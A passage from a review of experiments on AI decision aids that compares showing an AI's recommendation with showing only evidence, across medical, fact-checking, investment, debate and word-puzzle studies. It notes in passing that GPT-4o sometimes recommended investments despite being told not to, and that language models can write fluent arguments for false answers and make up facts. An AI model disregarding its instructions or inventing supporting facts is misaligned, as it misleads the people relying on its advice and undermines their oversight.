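Mastrianni and colleagues describe three earlier experiments on AI advice under time pressure, all with non-experts. When Charvi Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start, those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. When Shiye Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer first, those with more time were more willing to change it to match the AI's. In both experiments, less time made people more likely to keep the first answer, whether it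 was the AI's or their own. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that people in a hurry answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before giving their own first answer rather than after.

Time pressure can therefore increase underreliance as well as overreliance. Underreliance can increase if people form an opinion before the AI's answer arrives, which seems to have happened in the trauma experiment. Showing the recommendation sooner might fix that, but a system that recommends treatment before the examination is complete has less information and will make more mistakes. If it waits, the team may already be preparing the wrong treatment.

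Neither kind of AI help changed how long participants took to reach a first answer (p = .87) or a final one (p = .34). These results are a poor measure of the time needed to weigh evidence, because the recorded voice set the pace and participants had only 30 seconds after the description ended. In Kornowicz's income experiment, which had no such limit, evidence added 10 to 16 seconds per case, which would have taken up roughly a third to a half of those 30 seconds.

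### Clinicians disagreed about recommendations

Before the experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what an aid for transfusion decisions should show. Seventeen wanted it to recommend a treatment, and 15 wanted the information behind the recommendation. Only three wanted to know how accurate the system was.

The people who then used the aid were more divided. Eighteen of the 35 said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued being contradicted, even by a wrong recommendation, "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Others complained that they did not know how the system had been trained, or that it ignored the many factors that affect such decisions.

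Some clinicians feared that overriding a recommendation could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. A surgical resident thought that junior doctors would find overriding one especially hard. Miller's design would reduce this problem, because there would be no recorded recommendation for a doctor to reject. But a lawyer could still point to evidence that the aid showed and the doctor discounted.

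Participants ranked both kinds of AI help as more effective than no AI. Only the summary with the recommendation was significantly more popular overall than no AI, and participants did not significantly prefer either kind of help to the other.

They worried much less about the summary, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". This confidence is risky because people who regard a display as neutral have less reason to check it, and, as another resident pointed out, software can mislead by highlighting the wrong finding or leaving out an important one. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest also listing the information the team has not yet collected. That might help with misleading evidence like that in the house-price study.

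### Skin cancer: the same comparison with a doctor's task

*From Evidence to Decision*, by Le, Miller and three colleagues, extends their comparison of the two designs from house prices to skin cancer. Participants judged 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions, eight with each design. For each photograph, they divided 100 points among seven diagnoses, ranging from ordinary moles to melanoma.

The recommending design showed participants the AI's diagnosis and the evidence for and against only that diagnosis, as its tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid*, explained. The evidence-presenting design let them select as many of the seven diagnoses as they liked and see the evidence for and against each. Its tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, warned that the software could find wrong evidence or weigh evidence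 incorrectly.

The skin cancer study is closer to Miller's proposal than the house-price experiment was. Someone who can recognise a melanoma has a hypothesis to start from, and seven options are enough that it matters which ones they examine. But unlike the software in Miller's own skin cancer example, the software here did not narrow the list, so a participant who wanted to be thorough had to go through seven sets of evidence for each photograph.

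The image tool, which the researchers call EvaSkan, has to turn a photograph into evidence that a person can read. *Visual Evaluative AI* describes the method:

1. A neural network trained on 7,000 images, 1,000 for each diagnosis, converts the photograph into a long list of numbers.
2. A second program reduces these numbers to a few visual patterns that recur across the training images.
3. The tool calculates the weight of evidence of each pattern for each diagnosis, as it did for the facts about houses.
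4. The screen highlights each pattern on the lesion, next to five training images that contain the same pattern.

Simplifying the image in this way hardly affected accuracy. On 140 test images, the best version with eight patterns had an F1 score of 80.6, compared with 80.3 for the original network. The F1 score falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. Seven patterns, the number used in the user study, were enough to match the original network, but five were too few.

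The software finds these patterns by itself and does not name them, so users have to work out what each one represents from the highlighted areas and examples. The study's supplement, *Domain 2*, describes the seven patterns as reddish structures, whitish veils, irregular dots and globules, three kinds of irregular pigmentation, and hair.

Le and colleagues had earlier used hair as an example of evidence that a doctor should ignore. The three pigmentation patterns are a less obvious problem, because the tool adds up their weights as though they were independent. If a lesion has uneven colour, the tool might count nearly the same evidence three times. An experienced doctor could notice this and discount the extra bars, but a beginner would probably see three separate reasons for the diagnosis.

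After the 16 photographs, participants compared the designs by answering four questions on a scale from −5 (the recommending design is best) to +5 (the evidence-presenting design is best). The researchers then interviewed them about the reliability of the two designs and the quality of the evidence. They also asked whether participants had used the bars or the highlighted areas, and what evidence they had found themselves in the original photograph. The last question is directly relevant to Miller's hope that people will combine the software's evidence with their own expertise.

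Le and colleagues call their findings promising in the abstract, without giving figures for either design. Preferences and interviews can reveal whether people understood the evidence, but they are not reliable measures of accuracy, as the residents' ratings in the 2024 x-ray study showed. The two designs were also used on different photographs, so any comparison of accuracy would have to allow for the possibility that one set of eight was harder.

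### What clinicians asked for in a working clinic

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* is a case study that followed a development team at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months. The team's software estimated a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain, from a three-minute video of the baby moving. Specialists usually can't diagnose the disorder with confidence until a child is one or two years old. The team tested the software on nine babies with three clinicians, who saw each estimate only after they had decided on the baby's further care.

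The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say, so the team showed them only a percentage and waited for questions. For the first baby, the software's estimate of 1% matched the clinicians' opinion, and they said little. The estimate for the second baby was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked whether she could see what the software had seen in the video, to find out whether "we are thinking alike".

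The developers then watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves. One replayed ten seconds of video until the other two saw the sign she had noticed. The team copied this with a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video. When the graph showed a higher risk near the end of the third baby's video, the clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and judged that it was probably a coincidence.

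The clinicians wanted to check the evidence themselves, as Miller would expect, and showed little interest in how the software worked. But they also saw the software's estimate, as in a recommending design, and they often looked again because they disagreed with it. For the eighth baby, the software estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one said. She watched the video again and did a further assessment, and the baby did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

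A display that withheld the estimate might not have prompted that second look. The clinician's reaction can also be read as a warning, since she doubted herself before she doubted the software. A related risk, according to the study, is that clinicians who find a plausible sign in a highlighted piece of video may assume that the software detected the same sign, and trust it too much. The graph did not show whether the clenched fist had affected the estimate.

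According to the study, the time spent on the extra checking is worthwhile when a clinician is accountable for the outcome, but is likely to disappoint a hospital that bought the software to save time. The study had no comparison group and does not report which babies turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it shows what three specialists found useful but not whether their decisions improved. Two of its four authors were also informants, and one of those two may profit if the software is sold.

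## Evidence supplied by language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model can write arguments for or against almost any answer in ordinary sentences, so users no longer have to learn to read charts like those in the house-price study. But it can also write a fluent argument for a false answer and make up facts to support it. In Kornowicz's income experiment, a language model only put another model's numbers into words. In other studies, the language model wrote the arguments itself or commented on the user's own reasoning. Some of these studies hid the AI's answer and others showed it, which determines whether a study can test Miller's proposal.

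### Arguments for "true" and for "false"

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs directly in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by showing the AI's verdict to some participants and hiding it from others. Participants judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half were true, and all were written to be hard to judge. The AI was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each claim, it received ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote either one explanation with a verdict or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

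The 80 participants worked in five groups of 16. For each group, the table separates the claims where the AI's single verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

| What participants saw with the claim | AI's verdict | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hidden | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | Hidden | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | Shown | 87% | 35% |
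| Explanations for "true" and for "false" | Hidden | 73% | 56% |
| One explanation and the ten paragraphs | Shown | 87% | 43% |

On these true-or-false claims, replacing one explanation with two cut overreliance from 65% to 44% and raised underreliance from 13% to 27%. Both changes were statistically significant. When the AI was wrong about a claim, people with no help were also wrong 51% of the time, so the paired explanations removed the harm done by the wrong verdicts but did little more.

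The house-price study found the same trade-off. Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) also found it in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, where people used an aid without a language model to predict where a ship was heading.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the trade was a bad one overall because the AI was right about 78% of the claims. Participants with one explanation were 74% accurate. Weighting the figures in the table gives about 69% for those with two. The same figures show how often the AI would have to be wrong for two explanations to be better. If a is the share of claims the AI gets right, the two designs are equal when

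0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) = 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a), which gives a = 0.60

Two explanations would therefore do better only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. This assumes that the AI's error rate would not change how people respond to its right and wrong verdicts. The estimate is also rough, because each group had only 16 people and each person saw about four AI errors.

Participants wrote down how they had decided. The most common method, in 42% of the answers, was to choose the more convincing side. The researchers had asked the AI to argue both ways, but in another 27% of the answers, participants noticed that both explanations supported the same verdict, so the display still revealed the AI's answer.

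Some bad arguments were easy to spot. One claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument for "false" was that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim. Readers couldn't detect other errors from the explanations alone. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. He was third according to one explanation and fifth according to the other, and a reader who didn't follow baseball couldn't tell which was right.

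Readers could check each claim against the Wikipedia paragraphs, which contained all the necessary evidence for 82% of the claims. The paragraphs also didn't include the AI's verdict, but readers had to work out what the information meant, as they did with the summary in the trauma experiment. People who read paired explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who read the paragraphs. Si and colleagues recommend reading the paragraphs, although this took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

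Current models are far better than GPT-3.5 and would give fewer wrong verdicts, which favours showing the verdict. They would also make fewer mistakes like the one about Neptune's moons, so people might find it harder to tell which of two arguments was false.

### Pros and cons in a conversation

In *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, presented in 2024, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues hid the AI's answer from all participants. No group received a recommendation and none worked without help, so the study tests whether people can use evidence supplied by a language model but not whether it improves their decisions.

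Their system, EADS, is meant to let a user ask about each possible answer in turn:

1. A classifier, which is a separate model, gives every possible answer a score.
2. Three explanation methods, including SHAP, each label every feature of the case as for, against or neutral towards each answer.
3. A formula measures how far the three methods agree.
4. A language model turns the labels and agreement scores into replies to the user's questions.

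The agreement formula is

Agreement = 1 + Σ pⱼ log₂(1 − |xⱼ − μ| ÷ 3)

Here x is 1 for "against", 2 for "neutral" and 3 for "for", p is the share of methods that chose each label, and μ is the average label. If two methods say "against" and one says "neutral", the score is 77%. If two say "against" and one says "for", the score is 48%, which seems high for methods that contradict each other. Under the paper's rule, an even split between "for" and "against" should score zero, but this formula gives 42%.

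High agreement among the three methods also doesn't mean the evidence is right, because all three explain the same classifier. Yet 72% of participants gave one of the top two ratings when asked whether having three methods made the system more reliable.

The 50 participants read one message from an online discussion group and ten prepared exchanges about it, rather than conversing with EADS themselves. They then decided whether the message's topic was atheism, Christianity, space or computer graphics. Forty-four correctly chose atheism and six chose Christianity. They might have done as well with the message alone.

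Ermellino and colleagues argue that EADS helps people catch the classifier's mistakes. A classifier they trained for comparison classified 91% of the messages on atheism correctly, slightly better than the participants' 88%, but the participants judged only one message. Testing the argument would require several messages that the classifier got wrong.

About two-thirds of participants were satisfied with the system and thought it could help people make decisions. They gave these ratings just after learning the correct answer, and most had answered correctly.

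### Feedback on the user's own plan

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a recommendation with feedback that usually did not include one. The researchers told GPT-4o not to recommend specific investments in its feedback, but it occasionally did so during testing.

The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose from 31 exchange-traded funds (bundles of shares bought like a single share). They invested pretend money for a fictional, cautious 40-year-old who wanted a varied portfolio for about ten years. After a first round without AI, each participant used both assistants in random order, one per round.

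RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell when the participant pressed a button. With ExtendAI, participants first wrote out their plan and reasons, and the tool then returned the text with comments in bold about risk, variety and overlap between funds. One participant had intended to buy only one of two biotechnology funds until a comment from ExtendAI showed that they had different focuses.

This is close to Miller's idea of having the user supply a hypothesis and the software test it. But ExtendAI commented mainly on the plan the user had written, so it offered little help with plans the user had not thought of. One participant wanted it to be "less stuck in my way of doing things".

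| Result | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Increase in countries covered by the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

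Writing the plan took 8.4 minutes on average, which accounts for nearly all the extra time with ExtendAI. One participant suggested letting people mark intended trades and add a line of reasoning to each, which might be much quicker.

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, mainly because portfolios became more evenly spread across countries, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase in the number of countries differed by 0.7 between the two designs, which means little with 21 participants and so much variation between them (standard deviations of 5.9 with ExtendAI and 4.2 with RecommendAI). The spread across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory.

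With RecommendAI, 18 people were confident in their decisions but only nine were satisfied with the results. With ExtendAI, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. One explanation Reicherts and colleagues suggest is that ExtendAI gave people a better understanding of the risks. Another is that people felt less responsible for decisions based on a recommendation and blamed the assistant when they lost money. Because the researchers had made up the future prices, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible.

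Feedback on a person's own plan can strengthen their existing opinion. "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy," one participant said. Participants who already had a detailed plan said they gained little, and some dismissed the feedback as noise, much as most doctors in the 2024 x-ray study kept their wrong first answers. Participants who were still undecided found the feedback more useful.

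### Evidence one click away from the verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed every participant the AI's verdict, so their experiment tests a recommending design with on-demand evidence. It can show how people use evidence when they already know the AI's answer, but not whether they would decide better without that answer.

The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a verdict of "true" or "false" from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, and its confidence as a percentage. Participants could click on two boxes to see the documents on which the model had based its verdict. The model was right about four claims and wrong about the other four.

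One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty. The three groups saw different text about the verdict:

- The verdict-explanation group (69 people) read why the claim was false, including a quotation from one document that a good site could recover the energy within three years.
- The uncertainty-explanation group (70 people) read which passages had made the AI more or less certain.
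- The no-explanation group (69 people) saw only the verdict and the percentage again, in a sentence.

The researchers calculated the certainty percentage from entropy, the measure used in the house-price study, so a low figure meant that the model was undecided. "False, 31%" was easy to misread as a 69% chance that the claim was true.

Participants then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and ticked the kinds of information behind their choice.

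| Result | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| Decisions based partly on the explanation | 61% | 59% | 34% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

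Across all three groups, participants cited evidence most often, for 68% of their decisions, compared with 52% for the explanation, 41% for the verdict, 31% for the AI's certainty and 20% for their own knowledge. Only three participants never opened a document.

Explanations made people significantly less likely to open every document, but had little effect on how often they said they had used the evidence. Both explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so some participants may have felt they had seen enough after reading the explanation and one document. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but the reader may never find the passage that contradicts the verdict if the explanation leaves it out.

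In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened everything, almost the same as the 63% in Kornowicz's on-demand group, who had no AI answer to rely on. Warren and colleagues contrast their figure with earlier studies, in which people clicked on 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. The documents in their study opened on the same screen, which took less effort than visiting another website. Fact-checking may also have encouraged people to look for evidence.

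Participants in a small pilot study had preferred evidence even more strongly. When asked whether each claim was true or false, they concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. To draw attention back to the AI, the researchers instead asked whether participants would use its prediction and limited them to five minutes per claim.

The new question makes the results hard to compare with overreliance in other experiments. Participants used 36% of the AI's wrong predictions, but the alternative was to ask for more research, which took them no extra work and did not commit them to an answer. In real work, someone would have to do that research. The same option makes it unclear whether rejecting a correct prediction was a mistake, especially when the prediction was uncertain. Participants used 63% of the AI's more certain predictions and 47% of the others.

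Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used wrong predictions, whereas persuasive explanations had increased overreliance in several earlier experiments. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence helped people notice flaws in the explanations. This is plausible, and some participants described doing so, but the experiment cannot test it because every group had the documents. Si and colleagues compared explanations with and without the Wikipedia paragraphs used as evidence. When the AI was wrong, adding the paragraphs raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

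People who trusted the AI less tended to rely more on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29), while those who trusted it more tended to rely more on the explanations (0.26). "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant wrote. If this holds elsewhere, a weakness of on-demand evidence is that the people most inclined to accept a wrong verdict are the least likely to check it.

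The results on trust and following the AI's advice are less clear. Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 overall but negative correlations within all three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for both to be true, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

The researchers withheld the documents' sources so that participants wouldn't judge the documents by reputation, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants tried to work out the sources anyway, and some treated statistics as a sign of quality. A language model that fills its arguments with numbers could easily mislead such readers.

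### Two opposing advocates or a single adviser

Some researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do have tested debates, in which two language models argue for opposite answers and a person picks one. Debate resembles an evidence-presenting design because the judge hears a case for each answer but no verdict. It is usually compared with a single adviser that argues for one answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about Covid-19, and found an accuracy of 70% after debates and 60% with a single adviser. The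 Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 and 0.335, so only the debates beat a constant answer of 50%. The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), found that people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics rose from 41% to 58% with debates and went from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. But the debate group had started lower, and the percentages imply final scores of 53 out of 92 and 39 out of 80, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

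A single adviser resembles a recommendation because the person hears only one side from the AI and has to accept or reject it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this can cause automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Rahman and colleagues' results fit that description. Their published counts show that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. By the definitions used for other experiments, underreliance was 16% and overreliance was 63%.

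The likeness fails because the researchers decide which answer the adviser defends, and make it the wrong one half the time. A recommendation is the answer the AI considers most likely, and people who follow a good AI will usually be right. Following this adviser is no better than tossing a coin. If people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser would match the debates' 70% accuracy once it was right about 70% of the time:

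0.84a + 0.37(1 − a) = 0.70, which gives a = 0.70

Many AI decision aids are more accurate than that, so the advantage of debate in these experiments is not evidence that hiding a fairly accurate AI's recommendation would improve decisions.

Debates also differ from the displays Miller proposed because each side can attack the other's argument. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a test with a language model as the judge, removing the quotations lowered accuracy because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. The paired explanations about Joe Torre had neither rebuttals nor verified quotations, either of which might have shown readers which ranking was false.

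## Word puzzles and the amount of evidence people require, 2026

Two people can make the same number of mistakes but different kinds of mistake. A forensic analyst who is easily convinced will accuse innocent people, while one who is hard to convince will let guilty people go. In March 2026, Benk and Miller argued that recommendations make people easier to convince, and that researchers who measure only accuracy will miss the change. In their experiment, people who saw a recommendation required less evidence before answering yes. The paper does not report the facts needed to tell whether this made their decisions worse.

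### A theme among 16 words

The 290 participants were members of the British public, recruited through Prolific. Each worked through 20 puzzles, which took a median of 35 minutes. A puzzle had 16 words and a possible theme. Participants said whether the theme was present and, if they thought it was, picked out the words that supported it.

The puzzles came from the "walls" in the British television quiz Only Connect, in which 16 words form hidden groups and some of the words are meant to mislead. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), which describes the dataset, gives the example of a wall with Churchill, Marx and Castro. The names suggest a theme of historical figures, which distracts people from the real groups. A solver can fall for a false theme like this one, or be so wary of traps that they miss a real one.

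Benk and Miller generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and arranged for it to be right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned participants to five groups:

- The control group had no AI help.
- The recommendation group saw the AI's answer, yes or no.
- The explanation group saw the AI's answer, an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was.
- The alternatives group saw the AI's answer and could explore other interpretations of the words.
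- The evidence group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but did not see an answer.

Participants received feedback on the first ten puzzles, which served as training, but not on the ten test puzzles that followed.

### Hits, false alarms and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory measures how well people tell yes cases from no cases separately from how readily they say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), the guide that Benk and Miller cite for their method, gives an example from medicine. In 1949, a speaker told American radiologists that they sometimes disagreed about the same x-ray. Researchers later discovered that this happened because some radiologists were readier than others to call an image abnormal.

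The theory assumes that each case gives a person an impression that can be weak or strong. Puzzles that contain the theme make a stronger impression on average, but misleading words make some puzzles without it feel convincing. The person sets a threshold, called the decision criterion, and answers yes when the impression exceeds it. A yes is a hit if the theme is present and a false alarm if it is absent. A no is a miss if the theme is present.

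Researchers can't observe the impressions, but they can infer them from two rates. H is how often the person says yes when a puzzle has the theme, and F is how often the person says yes when it doesn't.

Sensitivity: d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

Decision criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, and a higher d' means they are better at telling them apart. A c of zero means the person favours neither answer, a positive c means they lean towards no, and a negative c means they lean towards yes.

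Suppose Ann and Ben, two fictional participants, each judge 100 puzzles, half of which contain the theme.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| Misses | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms, out of 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Correct answers, out of 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51 | −0.5 × (0.25 − 1.28) = +0.51 |

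Ann and Ben are equally accurate and equally good at telling the puzzles apart. But if the puzzles were criminal cases, Ann would accuse 20 innocent people and clear five guilty ones, while Ben would accuse five innocent people and clear 20 guilty ones. Benk and Miller call this kind of shift a "hidden bias" because it does not show up in the accuracy figures.

A different criterion can also change a person's accuracy without changing their ability. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people taking a memory test, one who gets 84% of the answers right and one who gets 74%. They have equal ability (a d' of 2), and the second person scores lower only because they say yes too readily.

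### Similar scores but different thresholds

Brier scores did not differ significantly between the five groups. Benk and Miller do not mention asking participants for probabilities, and if participants answered only yes or no, the Brier score is the share of wrong answers.

The evidence group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, and the recommendation group was the fastest, at 28.9 seconds. Evidence also slowed people down in the income study. Benk and Miller measured self-reported mental effort but did not report the result, so it is unclear whether participants found the extra 20 seconds tiring. They also did not report overreliance or underreliance, so it is unclear whether the evidence group repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes.

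The groups did differ in their decision criterion. The 95% confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | Criterion compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 | .002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.22 | < .001 |
| Recommendation with alternatives | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 | < .001 |
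| Evidence | −0.09 | −0.21 to +0.03 | .137 |

All three groups that saw the AI's answer required significantly less evidence than the control group. Benk and Miller conclude that the evidence-presenting design keeps people's thresholds similar to those of people with no AI. The interval for the evidence group supports only a weaker claim, because it includes both no change and a fall of 0.19, the same as in the recommendation group. Showing similarity requires an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter.

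The paper does not report a direct comparison between the evidence group and the groups that saw an answer. If the groups were about the same size, the difference between any two of them has a standard error of about 0.06, which allows a rough comparison. The evidence group's criterion was 0.10 higher than the recommendation group's (p ≈ .10), 0.12 higher than the alternatives group's (p ≈ .05), and 0.25 higher than the explanation group's (p < .001). These p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

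The comparison with the alternatives group comes closest to isolating the effect of hiding the answer, because both groups could explore the puzzle for themselves. Its result is borderline. The clearest difference is between showing evidence without an answer and showing an answer with an explanation. This fits experiments by Bansal and colleagues, and by others, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI.

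Another experiment found that people shown an AI's output in different formats can have similar sensitivity but different criteria. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked Londoners whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Only 10% of the pairs showed two different men. One group saw the software's similarity score for each pair, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". The software improved sensitivity by a similar amount in both groups, but the group without scores was more inclined to say "match" and so missed more of the mismatches.

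Participants were more inclined to say "match" even in their first judgement of each pair, before they saw the software's answer. Seeing answers to earlier pairs had apparently changed how they judged new ones. Benk and Miller describe a similar process in which recommendations act as a "moving anchor". However, Mueller and colleagues find the shift unsurprising, because it makes sense to say "match" more often when 90% of the pairs match. They also found that showing how certain the software was was associated with a smaller shift. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, the group that saw signs of uncertainty had the largest shift, possibly because it also saw explanations.

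### Changes between training and test

Participants in the recommendation and explanation groups significantly lowered their thresholds between the training and test puzzles, while those in the control and evidence groups did not. Benk and Miller see this as a sign that recommendations gradually change people's strategy.

Learning could produce the same pattern, because participants received feedback on the training puzzles, and someone who kept missing real themes had good reason to say yes more often. The paper also does not report whether the change was significantly larger in the groups with recommendations than in the others, and a significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differed.

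Sensitivity improved in every group, and most in the evidence group. Benk and Miller suggest that recommendations discourage the effort people need to get better at a task. This would fit Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learned more when the AI's answer was hidden. But the puzzle participants still had AI help during the test, so it did not measure what they could do alone. All groups also worked on the same puzzles, and if the last ten were easier, sensitivity would have risen without any learning.

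### When a lower threshold is better

A lower threshold is a harmful bias only if the original threshold was better. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best one. In terms of c, it is:

Best c = (1 ÷ d') × log [(no cases ÷ yes cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

If themes are present in half the puzzles and both mistakes are equally bad, the formula becomes log(1) ÷ d', so the best criterion is zero. People should require more evidence when themes are rare or false alarms are the worse mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same principle to people who check AI-assisted work for errors and defines overreliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

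Benk and Miller report a baseline criterion of 1.16, which is very cautious. They do not report how many puzzles contained the theme, or whether one mistake was worse for participants than the other. If about half the puzzles contained the theme and both mistakes were equally bad, moving from 1.16 towards zero would have been an improvement. Benk and Miller do not discuss this possibility, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

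The table shows the effect on a person with a d' of 1, a value chosen for illustration, when half the puzzles contain the theme.

| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (control) | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| 1.07 (evidence) | 28% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.97 (recommendation) | 32% | 7% | 62% |
| 0.95 (recommendation with alternatives) | 33% | 7% | 63% |
| 0.82 (recommendation with explanation) | 37% | 9% | 64% |
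| 0 (best under these assumptions) | 69% | 31% | 69% |

On these assumptions, the explanation group's "bias" would have raised accuracy by four percentage points. That is less than one extra correct answer in 20 puzzles, and an experiment with about 58 people in each group could easily have missed it.

The lower threshold would also have helped if themes had been somewhat rarer. For a person with this sensitivity, all three shifts raise accuracy if more than about 27% of the puzzles contain the theme, and lower it if fewer than roughly 25% do.

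The conclusion can also reverse if one kind of error is worse than the other. If half the puzzles have themes and a false alarm is about three times as bad as a miss, a criterion of 1.16 is right for this person. Benk and Miller have such cases in mind, and their paper opens with two fictional forensic analysts searching for a suspect. An analyst who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed suspect should use a criterion of 2.3, and a recommendation that lowered it would do harm. But the study's participants were solving word puzzles, and the paper mentions no penalty for a false alarm.

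The figure of 1.16 may be misleading because it is the intercept of a regression, which equals the control group's average only if the other variables in the model, such as age, are coded so that zero means a typical person. An average that high is hard to reach with ten puzzles in each phase. If five of the ten contain the theme, someone who always answers no has an H and an F of zero, which makes Z infinite. A common correction described by Stanislaw and Todorov replaces zero with half a case, or 10% here, which gives a criterion of 1.28. Someone who finds one theme and has no false alarms gets 1.06. A true average of 1.16 would therefore mean that the control group almost never answered yes.

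The paper does not report which correction the researchers used, or whether a yes counted as a hit when the participant picked the wrong supporting words. Either choice could have raised the figure. If the control group was less cautious than the figure suggests, the recommendations may have pushed some people past the best threshold. With themes in half the puzzles, and misses and false alarms counted as equally bad, the explanation group's shift of 0.34 reduces errors only if the control group's criterion was above 0.17, and the recommendation group's shift of 0.19 does so only if it was above about 0.10.

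Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame bias for poor decisions only if participants had the information a rational person would need to find the best answer. That includes how the researchers will score each kind of mistake and how common each outcome is. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flawed behaviour, only ten met this standard in at least one condition. Hullman and colleagues accept solved examples as a substitute for stating the frequencies, so the training puzzles would have helped. But ten puzzles give only a rough idea of how often themes occur or how often the AI is right.

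### Good advice should change the threshold

Someone whose threshold never changes is ignoring the AI's answer. Meyer and Kuchar point out that people should require less evidence when a useful aid's answer is yes and more when it is no. The threshold should stay the same only if the aid is worthless. Benk and Miller, however, want people to keep a stable threshold, because a person who supervises an AI has to notice when it is wrong.

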